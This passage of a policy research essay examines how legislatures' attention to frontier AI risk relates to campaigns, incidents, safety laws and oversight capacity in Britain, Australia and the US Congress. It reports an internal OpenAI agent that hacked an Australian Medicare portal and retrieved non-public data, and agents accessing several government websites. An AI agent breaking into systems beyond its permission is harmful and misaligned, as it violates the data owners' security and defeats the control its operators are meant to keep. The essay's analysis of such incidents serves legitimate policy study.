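In Britain, part of the rise in attention to superintelligence came from organised campaigning. The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prevent superintelligence from being developed. According to the transcripts on Parallel Parliament, Lord Fairfax thanked the group for its support "in preparing this speech" when he opened the Lords debate of 8 January 2026. Lord Hunt opened the debate of 29 January by thanking ControlAI for "the support it is giving me", but did not say whether that included help with his speech.

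Hunt had also asked the oral question on superintelligent AI three days earlier. By July, Berger, who had asked the 3 February question, was leading a ControlAI campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Peers with a known link to ControlAI therefore opened all four Lords exchanges described earlier, which took place within 27 days, though Berger's link may have begun after her question.

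The three peers' demands also overlapped. Fairfax and Hunt both wanted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, and Fairfax and Berger both wanted the government to recognise the threat. A shared briefing could explain the similarity, but so could reading the same public warnings.

Campaigners may, however, have supplied wording to members who already cared about the issue. Fairfax told the Lords that he had first spoken about the subject in his twenties, after reading *The Silicon Idol*, and had raised it again two years before the January debate. ControlAI is therefore unlikely to have created his concern.

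Hunt also gave reasons for speaking that included a warning that week from Amodei, a December report by the government's AI Security Institute, and a remark at Davos the week before by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that he would support a pause if others joined. A lead–lag test might suggest that the news prompted Hunt's speech, although the campaign was active at the same time.

A campaign can affect the records without changing how worried anyone is. It can encourage members to speak in the same month, which produces a spike, and give them standard terms such as "superintelligence", which raises a keyword dictionary's recall.

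To find out whether campaigners increase members' attention to frontier AI risk, a researcher would need the date each member first met them. Suppose 20 members first meet campaigners in January and 20 others in June, and each group raised the subject 8 times in the four months before January. From February to May, the first group raises it 30 times and the second 10 times. The first group's count has risen by 22 and the second's by 2, so the meetings probably added about 20 contributions. This estimate would be too high if the campaigners met the most receptive members first.

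Ahmed reports that more than 125 UK lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign and that the group is also active in Germany, Canada and the United States. When attention rises in several parliaments at once, researchers usually look for a shared cause such as a new product, but here the cause could be a single campaign. Speeches organised by a campaign still count as attention, since members used limited time to make them, but that attention may fade faster if the campaign stops.

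### The Medicare breach as a focusing event

The clearest test of whether incidents cause sudden rises in attention comes from Australia. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages to reconstruct who learned of the breach and when.

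| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 20 August | Parliament sets up a joint select committee on AI |
| 8 September | Coxon posts the warning about extinction in the United States |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
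| By 24 September | The government tells the public |
| 6 October | The committee questions OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator |
| 23 November | A minister tables the emails and messages at a senator's request |

The breach happened on 19 June, but the public learned of it 97 days later, so an event study centred on 19 June would show no reaction. It would be better to centre the study on 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement. The breach also fails one part of Birkland's definition, because officials knew about it before the public did.

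Parliament had set up its committee 35 days before the announcement. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, the opposition politicians Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support for what they called their own initiative. The committee already had until 30 November to report, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). Submissions closed on 14 September, so most of the written evidence cannot have dealt with the breach.

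Attention to AI in Australia was already rising before the breach. By 24 August, Webb and colleagues could list a Senate inquiry into AI and data centres, a New South Wales inquiry into data centres and a planned royal commission on AI in South Australia. The federal government had also promised legislation for early 2027. A simple comparison of the months before and after 24 September would attribute growth that was already under way to the breach.

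The breach changed what the committee talked about. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew from the United States to testify and conceded that the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. The inquiry was due to take place anyway, so a count of hearings would show only one more session, but a count of the words spoken about agents that act without permission would almost certainly show a jump.

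The breach also influenced the government's plans. The day after Coker's report, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026) described possible rules requiring AI companies to report security breaches. By November the government was promising a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) presents the regulator as a response to the breach. The committee's final report, which made more than 40 recommendations, backed a regulator and called for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

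Kingdon's account explains this better than Birkland's. A committee was already at work and the government had promised a law, so members could act on the breach as soon as they heard of it. By contrast, members of the US House who were alarmed by Coxon's post had only four working days, and their leaders did not want a vote.

Coxon's warning also complicates the Australian case because it came 16 days before the government announced the breach, so a month-long window on either side of the announcement would include both events. If the Australian parliament met between 8 and 23 September, a researcher could measure the response to the warning alone and compare it with what members said after 24 September.

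## Whether attention is followed by safety legislation

Within seven weeks of announcing the Medicare breach, Australia's government promised an AI regulator, but that promise is not legislation. Very few legislatures have passed safety legislation for frontier AI, so most of the evidence on whether attention leads to law concerns AI laws in general.

### The correlation in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index plotted each country's mentions of AI in legislative proceedings from 2016 to 2024 against the number of AI-related laws it passed in those years. It concluded that countries whose parliaments discuss AI more tend to pass more AI laws. Belgium, Portugal and Russia were exceptions that passed many laws relative to how much they discussed AI.

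Stanford HAI gave no correlation coefficient, and the chapter has exact mention totals for only three countries. Spain had 1,200 mentions and 11 laws, and the UK had 710 mentions and 10 laws. Ireland had 659 mentions and at most three laws, since it is not among the 15 countries with the most laws. The three countries rank in the same order on both measures, but this would happen by chance one time in six.

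Adding the United States reverses the result, because it passed 27 laws, more than any other country, but had fewer mentions than Ireland. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1, falls from 1 for three countries to −0.2 for four. A sample of four is far too small to settle anything, but none of the four countries with the most laws (the United States, Portugal, Russia and Belgium) is among the three with the most mentions. The overall trend probably comes from countries further down the lists, many of which have few mentions and few laws.

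Belgium may be an exception only because of how the researchers collected the data. Its mentions may come from the parliament of the Brussels region. Stanford HAI's example of a Belgian law from 2024 is a royal decree, which the national government issues without a vote in parliament. The plot may therefore compare regional politicians' statements with national ministers' actions.

### Law counts depend on the source

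Stanford HAI took the law counts in its 2026 edition from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital policy changes, and covered only the G20 group of large economies. Nine countries have totals printed in both editions.

| Country | Laws, 2016–24 (2025 edition) | Laws, 2016–25 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
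| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 5 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |

Five of these nine totals fell when a year was added, which a correct running total cannot do. Italy's fell even though the country passed a national AI law in 2025. The American total should have been at least 28, because Congress passed the Take It Down Act, on intimate deepfakes, in May 2025.

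The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.47, or 0.70 without Russia. Two counts of the same thing should agree much more closely. If both are equally noisy, then by a standard formula for measurement error, even a perfect count of mentions could not have a correlation above about 0.69 (the square root of 0.47) with either column. The estimate is rough because it uses only nine countries, but a weak correlation between mentions and laws could reflect inaccurate law counts as easily as a weak link between attention and legislation.

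Stanford HAI's counts for American states are more stable because its search rule for them did not change. California had 42 laws by 2024 and passed 20 in 2025, which matches the total of 62 in the new edition. The totals for New York and Texas also add up.

### What the counted laws are about

Stanford HAI gives five laws from 2024 as examples. They set up an AI service centre in Austria and an advisory committee in Belgium, let a French regulator use AI against online piracy, require labels on AI-made political advertising in Latvia, and govern the use of personal data for AI in Russia. None places duties on frontier AI developers because of severe risks.

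By the end of 2025, only about four laws in democracies were clearly safety legislation: the European Union's AI Act, South Korea's framework act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Index's 2026 chart counts national laws, which excludes the two state laws, and it omits the EU although the EU belongs to the G20. A researcher who used it to study safety legislation would miss three of these four laws.

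### Bills also produce attention

Even a strong and well-measured correlation would not show that attention leads to laws, because bills themselves generate records. The 136 mentions of AI in US committee reports in 2023–24 partly reflect bills that were already moving. Similarly, once a government introduces an AI bill, members have to debate it, so the number of speeches rises before the law passes even if nobody was interested beforehand.

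Members can also call a hearing to promote a bill they have already planned. On 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents and used it to pitch his coming bill, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that by the next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. In a lead–lag test, this sequence would suggest that the hearing caused the bill, even though Hawley had planned the bill before the hearing.

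Researchers can partly correct for this problem in American hearings because the Comparative Agendas Project records whether each hearing considered a bill that had been referred to the committee. Excluding those hearings gives a measure of attention that pending bills did not directly produce, though it would keep Hawley's hearing, since the bill had not yet been introduced.

### A model with lags

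A lagged panel model follows many legislatures over time and asks whether high attention in one period is followed by more laws later. For counts of laws, a suitable version is:

$$\ln \mathbb{E}[Y_{i,t}] = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \sum_{k=1}^{6} \beta_k A_{i,t-k} + \delta B_{i,t-1}$$

- *Y* is the number of frontier safety laws that legislature *i* passes in half-year *t*, and 𝔼 means its expected value.
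- *A* is the share of the legislature's records that concerned frontier AI risk *k* half-years earlier, in percentage points, leaving out records about a pending bill.
- *B* is the number of frontier safety bills already pending at the end of the previous half-year.
- α covers lasting features of each legislature, such as having large AI companies in its territory.
- γ covers anything that affects every legislature in the same half-year, such as the release of ChatGPT.
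- Each β measures how laws respond to attention *k* half-years before, and δ measures how they respond to pending bills.

If β₂ is 0.3, a rise of one percentage point in attention predicts about 35% more laws a year later, because *e*^0.3 is about 1.35. The researcher should also run the model in reverse, with attention as the outcome and past bills as the predictor. If past bills predict attention but past attention doesn't predict laws, the correlation probably arises because bills draw attention.

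Attention may lead to laws mainly by prompting members to write bills, and holding the number of bills, *B*, constant would hide that effect. The model therefore needs to be fitted both with and without *B*.

The larger problem is that there were only four frontier safety laws by the end of 2025. A common rule of thumb is ten events per coefficient, so the seven β and δ coefficients alone would need about 70. A legislature that never passes such a law also drops out of the estimate in this kind of model, because its α can account for all its zeros. The researcher could then compare only the timing of one law in each of four places.

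A simpler test is to compare American states. California and New York, which later passed frontier safety laws, ranked first and ninth in the number of AI laws passed from 2016 to 2024. Two states drawn at random would both be in the top nine about 3% of the time, so states that legislate often on AI seem more likely to pass a frontier safety law. But both states are large and have strong technology industries, which could explain both their many AI laws and their frontier safety laws. Maryland, Virginia and Utah had each passed about twice as many AI laws as New York, and none had passed a frontier safety law by the end of 2025.

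Members of Congress propose far more AI bills than they pass, so earlier stages of the legislative process would provide more data. A researcher could test whether attention predicts which frontier safety bills get a committee vote.

### The four laws in order

**European Union.** The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, without specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament already had its special committee on AI, so attention to AI in general came before the proposal. Governments began to discuss general-purpose systems in 2022, and after ChatGPT appeared that November, the Parliament drafted its own obligations for their developers. The Parliament passed the final act in March 2024. Since August 2025, the act has required developers of general-purpose models to make disclosures and, for models that pose systemic risk, to assess and reduce that risk.

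Attention to the most capable models probably changed what the AI Act contains, but it did not produce the Act, since the bill was already under way. A count of laws would not show any such change, because the total would be one law either way.

Members of South Korea's National Assembly had proposed framework laws on AI for several years, and a combined bill lapsed when the assembly's term ended in May 2024. The next assembly passed a framework act that December. Stanford HAI describes it mainly as a basis for government strategy, industrial support and standards of trust. It also includes safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. South Korea had co-hosted an international summit on AI safety in May 2024, so the government had its own reasons to act. Nobody appears to have counted how often assembly members discussed severe risks.

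In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of frontier models before release and let the attorney general sue over harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that its standards were excessive. A report he commissioned warned in June 2025 of biological and nuclear misuse and recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

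In California, legislative attention came before both the veto of the earlier bill and the signing of SB 53, so it cannot explain why one failed and the other became law. SB 53 required less of companies, with disclosure in place of mandatory testing, and it followed a report that the governor had ordered. Legislators' interest kept the subject under discussion until there was a version he would sign.

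New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California's was still considering SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the Californian law. A model that treated the two states as independent would count the laws as separate responses to attention, although New York's final law partly copies California's.

### Congress

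Congress passed four of the 221 AI bills proposed in 2024, or 1.8%. It also passes only a few percent of bills on other subjects. Stanford HAI warns that its count may miss some laws, because Congress often folds smaller bills into a large one, such as the annual defence act, which then counts once. Congress had passed no frontier safety law by the end of 2025.

Some of the attention that came before this lack of action left no public record. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023. Both work at an advocacy group and objected to the off-the-record meetings at the time. Counts of hearings and witnesses therefore understate the Senate's attention that year and how much of it passed without leading to a safety law.

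The alarm of September 2026 offers a better test, because the proposals have dates. The main ones are below.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Under way before 8 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems (S.2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Yes |
| Kill switch bill in the House | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Yes |
| Frontier Act, a general AI framework | Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) | Yes, as a draft |
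| Senate Commerce Committee bill | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Probably, as talks |
| Kill switch bill in the Senate | Kennedy (R) | No sign of it |
| Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | No sign of it |
| Liability for hacking by AI agents | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | No sign of it |
| Framework on catastrophic risks | Senior Democrat on Senate Commerce | No sign of it |

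About half of the proposals were already under way. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced S.2938 in September 2025, almost a year before the alarm, and the publicity gave them a reason to press for a vote. In a letter to congressional leaders, which Solender reported, they cited agents that had hacked into public websites and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Counting only new bills would miss this effect of attention.

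The Senate Commerce Committee's bill seemed the likeliest to pass in 2026. Its progress through September shows how quickly the early momentum faded:

- On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce it the following week.
- A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described disputes over how far it should go.
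- On 14 September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.
- By 29 September the talks were at a standstill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

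Attention seems to have brought in more people with objections. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter among the companies, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the bill would let the industry police itself. Members also had more alternatives to support. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) counted three proposals from senators in mid-September, none with a vote scheduled. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the committee's senior Democrat published her own framework on catastrophic risks in October, on the same day that a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier to sue developers.

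The alarm may still have had an effect despite the stall. Three weeks is little time to pass a law, and the House had gone home for the election. In a letter dated 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, told the two candidates for majority leader that the Senate "is acting too slowly" on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked for a plan from the first day, including independent testing and rules on cyber and biological risks. Four days later one of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The party was still preparing its agenda for 2027 on 4 December, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Frontier AI risk had become an issue in a leadership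 contest, which is evidence that attention outlasted the first weeks, but Congress had not passed a frontier safety law.

### When a federal law removes safety duties

More federal legislation would not necessarily mean more safety duties. In July 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. That December a presidential order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' cooperation. According to Stanford HAI, the order made exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own purchases of AI. These exceptions do not cover laws like SB 53.

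Overriding state laws then became part of the bargaining over federal safety rules. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft in September also combined new federal duties with an override of state laws.

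If Congress passed a bill that overrode state AI safety laws and set weaker duties than California's, a count of federal safety laws would rise from zero to one, while developers would have fewer obligations than before. A study of safety legislation should therefore measure the duties in force, such as whether a developer must test a model before release, publish its safety plan or report an incident. Researchers can code each duty as present or absent in each place and year, so that a law that removes duties lowers the score.

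### Britain: much attention and no AI bill

The British Parliament had the second-highest number of mentions of AI from 2016 to 2024, but the peers who raised severe risks at the start of 2026 did not get the government to promise a bill. They could not force one because the government controls most of the time for legislation.

Members who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills, but few become law without the government's help. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced one in November 2023 to create an AI authority. The Lords passed it the following May, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election. He reintroduced it in 2025. A private member's bill on superintelligence faces the same obstacle. Both bills are good evidence of members' interest in the subject, but not of a coming law.

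A bill can fail at fewer points in Westminster than in Congress. A government with a majority can usually pass what it wants, so attention from backbenchers and peers matters mainly if it changes ministers' minds. Private meetings or a change of prime minister could also do that, without any change in the parliamentary record.

### Why attention often stops short of law

Agenda researchers have found the same gap on other subjects. In *Representation and Agenda Setting* (2004), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner compared the issues that Americans called most important with the subjects of congressional hearings and laws. Hearings followed the public's priorities closely, while laws followed them more loosely.

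Jones and Baumgartner attribute the gap between attention and legislation to institutional friction, the difficulty of reaching a decision under a legislature's rules. A committee chair can call a hearing alone, but a US law needs majorities in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003), which Jones wrote with Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen, tested the idea on year-to-year changes in several government activities. The more steps an activity required, the more it tended to stay almost unchanged for long periods and then jump sharply. Hearings changed more smoothly than budgets.

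A simple model shows why friction weakens the correlation between attention and laws. Let pressure for a law be

$$P_t = \lambda P_{t-1} + A_t$$

where *A* is attention in half-year *t* and λ is the share of the old pressure that survives from one half-year to the next. The legislature acts only when *P* exceeds a threshold *F*. With λ at 0.5 and attention of 2, 3, 2 and 6, pressure is 2, 4, 4 and 8. A legislature with a threshold of 7 passes a law in the fourth half-year, and one with a threshold of 9 passes nothing, although their members were equally attentive. In a comparison between countries, much of the difference in laws would come from *F*.

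The model also implies that a linear lagged panel model would fit badly, because most increases in attention would have no effect and one would appear to have a very large effect.

Hearings may still help bills in ways that take years to appear. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) found that committees hold hearings without a bill partly to claim a subject from rival committees, and that claiming it can later bring them bills on that subject. The House committee on China has held hearings on AI that touched on superintelligence. If the pattern holds, the effect of such hearings would show up in which committees handle AI bills some years later, and a study with a one-year lag would miss it.

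Crises can push a bill past the threshold. Solender points to the Congress of 2021–22, which passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But these examples are all successes, and a fair test would also include crises after which Congress did nothing.

Even if Democrats hold 56 Senate seats in 2027, the most Hickenlooper expected, a safety bill would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans, and two-thirds of the House.

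## Whether attention is followed by oversight capacity

President Trump can veto an AI safety bill, but he has no say over whether the Senate sets up its own AI committee or whom its committees hire. Building oversight capacity should therefore be easier than passing laws. It is harder to measure, though, because nobody records it all in one place.

### What researchers can count

Capacity has several parts, and each needs its own series.

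| Part of capacity | What to count | State of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Committee staff | Posts, and how many of the holders have technical training | Yearly totals for the US House from 1977; no known series on training |
| Research services | Posts at the in-house agencies that advise members | US totals since the mid-1970s, for all subjects together |
| Budgets | Money for those posts | Yearly, but mixed with unrelated spending |
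| Legal powers | Whether a committee or agency can demand documents or test a model | Dates of change, coded as present or absent |
| Permanent committees | Committees whose main subject is AI | Exact dates, but very few cases |
| Fellowships | Months of work by visiting experts | Scattered among the programmes that run them |

Only total staff and total budgets have data series long enough for statistical analysis, and neither isolates knowledge of AI. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, testimony to a House subcommittee in December 2025, Noveck said that the US legislative branch's funding had grown 8% over a decade and that 27% of the budget now goes to the Capitol Police and building renovation. A rise in the total budget could therefore go to security and buildings rather than oversight.

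A legislature's spending on its own use of AI is also a poor guide to its oversight capacity. According to Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing*, the Senate's sergeant-at-arms asked for $2.8 million for AI licences in fiscal 2027. The licences may help staff summarise bills or answer letters, but they don't give the Senate anyone who can judge a developer's safety tests.

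Fellows' time should be counted in months because they leave. Twelve fellows who each stay ten months provide ten person-years of work. If a new group replaces them every year, the annual total stays at ten person-years, even though no fellow has more than ten months' experience of the institution.

Control of a legal power can pass from one party to another without any change to the rules. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will take control of both chambers, and with it the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027. Committees could also issue subpoenas before that date, but normally only the majority could decide to do so. Researchers should therefore record which party can use a power as well as whether the power exists.

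Bodies that answer to ministers or the president belong in a separate column. A government institute that tests AI models adds to a country's knowledge, but legislators benefit only if it publishes its results or briefs them.

### Three patterns to look for

Attention and capacity could be linked in at least three ways. Attention may build capacity, if members who hold hearings find that they can't judge the answers and hire people who can. Experts already on staff may also draw members' attention to problems they discover. Or hearings may substitute for capacity, because they bring a chair publicity for little effort and outside witnesses supply the knowledge that permanent staff would otherwise have to provide.

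The invented figures below show hearings on AI and technical staff in a legislature over four years.

| Pattern | | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention builds capacity | Hearings | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| | Technical staff | 10 | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| Capacity generates attention | Hearings | 5 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| | Technical staff | 10 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Hearings substitute for capacity | Hearings | 5 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
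| | Technical staff | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

National totals can't always separate these patterns. If hearings rise while staffing stays flat, hearings may be a substitute for staff, hiring may take longer than four years, or the two may be unrelated. Comparing committees would help. If hearings substitute for staff, the committees that hold the most hearings on AI would hire fewer technical staff than similar committees, and would hold fewer hearings once they hire. If attention builds capacity, those committees would hire more.

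Nobody appears to have published such a test for frontier AI, so the evidence consists of dates and staff totals from a few countries.

### Congress has more hearings and fewer experts

Congress once had an office to advise members on complex technologies, the Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, the office produced about 750 reports in 23 years, or about 33 a year. Committee heads requested the reports, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them.

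Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's campaign for smaller government. The office cost $22 million a year at the time, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. By comparison, Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though some of that was on subjects other than AI.

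Noveck told the subcommittee that committee staff were roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, and that in-house expertise at the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Congressional Budget Office had fallen 45% since the mid-1970s. Together with the sevenfold rise in AI witnesses between 2022 and 2023, these figures look like evidence that hearings have replaced staff.

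The dates don't support that reading. Noveck's source for the 45% is a 2017 article, and the source on House staff ends in 2023, so most of the fall came before Congress paid much attention to AI. Neither figure can show what Congress did after the witness numbers rose. The 45% also covers all posts at the three agencies, including many that have nothing to do with technology.

The best evidence on recent capacity is the GAO's Science, Technology Assessment and Analytics team, set up in 2019 to take on the mission of the former Office of Technology Assessment. It has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. The team predates both ChatGPT and the surge in hearings, so neither can explain its creation, and it covers science and technology in general. Yearly staff numbers would show whether growth sped up after 2022, and a list of its reports would show how much of the work concerned AI. Kevin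 Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

Much of the other new expertise comes from outside Congress. The Horizon Fellowship places technology experts in Congress and federal agencies, TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career staff on AI policy. Critics object that such programmes often have links to the technology industry. Kosar is broadly positive about the programmes but asks why Congress relies on private money for people it could hire itself. Kosar thinks this is partly because voters assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more. If so, hearings would be a tempting substitute, since a chair can hold one without asking voters to pay for another post.

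The House also set up a bipartisan task force on AI, which reported in December 2024. Its recommendations included continued monitoring of AI's effects on industries and the country, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). The task force gave some members months of practice with the subject, but it was temporary, so it belongs in the capacity series only for the period when it was active.

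### Britain and Germany had capacity first

Britain's government launched the AI Safety Institute at its summit in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. One of its teams designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, and another funds research on keeping their behaviour in line with human intentions. The government exempted the institute from the usual civil service pay limits so it could compete for staff.

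The institute was therefore two years old when MPs and peers debated superintelligence in the winter of 2025–26. There is some evidence that its work informed those debates. On 18 December 2025 it published a report that found improvement in some of the capabilities an AI model would need to evade human control. The House of Lords Library, which prepares research for peers, cited that finding in its briefing for the debate of 8 January 2026. Lord Hunt mentioned the report in the debate on 29 January.

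Lord Fairfax also drew on the MI5 warning and ControlAI's help, so peers might well have held the debates without the institute's report. A researcher could check how many contributions cite the institute's findings and whether the members who cite them had raised the subject before.

Whether attention or capacity came first in Britain also depends on the search term. Parliament was already discussing artificial intelligence in general when the government founded the institute. ChatGPT had been out for a year, and the prime minister's summit was a response to the same wave of interest. The debates on superintelligence came after the institute, so counting only mentions of that word would put capacity first.

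Parliament's research services responded to the debates, though not necessarily by adding staff. The Commons Library published a briefing on AI safety on 9 December 2025, the day before the Westminster Hall debate. In this case, attention moved existing researchers onto the subject, a shift that could be measured by counting briefings on frontier AI risk but would not show up in a staff total. The Lords Library also lists earlier material, including an explainer and a glossary on AI from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, dated December 2023 and January 2024.

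The institute's legal footing is weak for a body of its importance. In January 2025 the government said it intended to make the institute a statutory body, meaning one established by act of Parliament. A Lords Library briefing a year later found that no AI safety bill had appeared. Without a statute, ministers can reorganise or close the institute, and it can test companies' models before release only if the companies agree.

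The American equivalent also began by executive decision. The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute after the British summit and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one in its 2024 spending law. Both are start-up figures and don't show what either body spends now.

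The Center's work has also reached legislators. *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, for the January 2026 hearing with Michael Kratsios, praises the Center's report on the national security implications of the Chinese company DeepSeek and calls the Center "a crucial hub for technical AI expertise". A subcommittee chair citing an agency's findings fits the idea that capacity generates attention, but these findings concerned Chinese competition, which Congress was already paying attention to.

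Germany is a clearer case because its capacity belongs to the parliament and long predates modern AI. Transformer reports that Germany never closed its equivalent of the Office of Technology Assessment, and that it was among the first countries to release a parliamentary study on generative AI, six months after ChatGPT came out. The US House task force reported about two years after ChatGPT came out. This comparison slightly overstates Germany's lead, since the GAO's technology team published a short explainer on generative AI in June 2023, but it still suggests that an office with permanent staff can respond before politicians have organised themselves. The case is good evidence of speed but not of influence, because nobody appears to have measured whether German members talked about AI more after the study.

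Australia may provide the clearest example of attention leading to oversight capacity. Within two months after the Medicare breach was announced, the government had promised a regulator and a parliamentary committee had recommended a permanent committee on AI. If parliament funds both in 2027, there will be a public record of the sequence of events and the reason for them. But opposition politicians had begun pressing for the first of these committees before the breach became public.

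### The proposals for an AI committee in Congress

The alarm of September 2026 produced a series of proposals for a new body to deal with AI.

| Date in 2026 | Proposer | Proposed body |
|---|---|---|
| By 11 September | Senator Ruben Gallego | Bipartisan select committee |
| 29 September | Senator Ben Ray Luján | Bipartisan Senate select committee |
| 23 October | Zoë Baird | Bipartisan commission of public and private members |
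| 19 November | Senator John Hickenlooper | Senate select committee |
| 23 November | Senator Chris Van Hollen | Bipartisan joint committee, and a new Office of Technology Assessment |

Luján wanted a select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular purpose, because Congress was struggling to keep pace with AI, according to Keith (2026) in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Giella reports that Van Hollen favored a joint committee, with members from both chambers, because AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. He argued that a joint committee could bring together a range of expert opinion and develop bipartisan bills. The proposed new technology office would be independent of the executive branch.

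*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, gives a narrower reason for creating such a committee, which is the danger of automated AI research and development, where AI systems do the work of building more capable ones.

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, preferred a commission and cited those that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. A commission can include people who understand the technology without hiring them permanently. Because it disbands, it would add knowledge for a year or two and then leave Congress with a report.

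*Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Senate Democrats still debating how to act quickly on AI in late November, when all these bodies were still proposals. The proposals fit the idea that attention builds capacity, since five came within eleven weeks of Jacob Coxon's warning. However, the contest for Senate majority leader, in which Van Hollen was a candidate, could also explain the last two.

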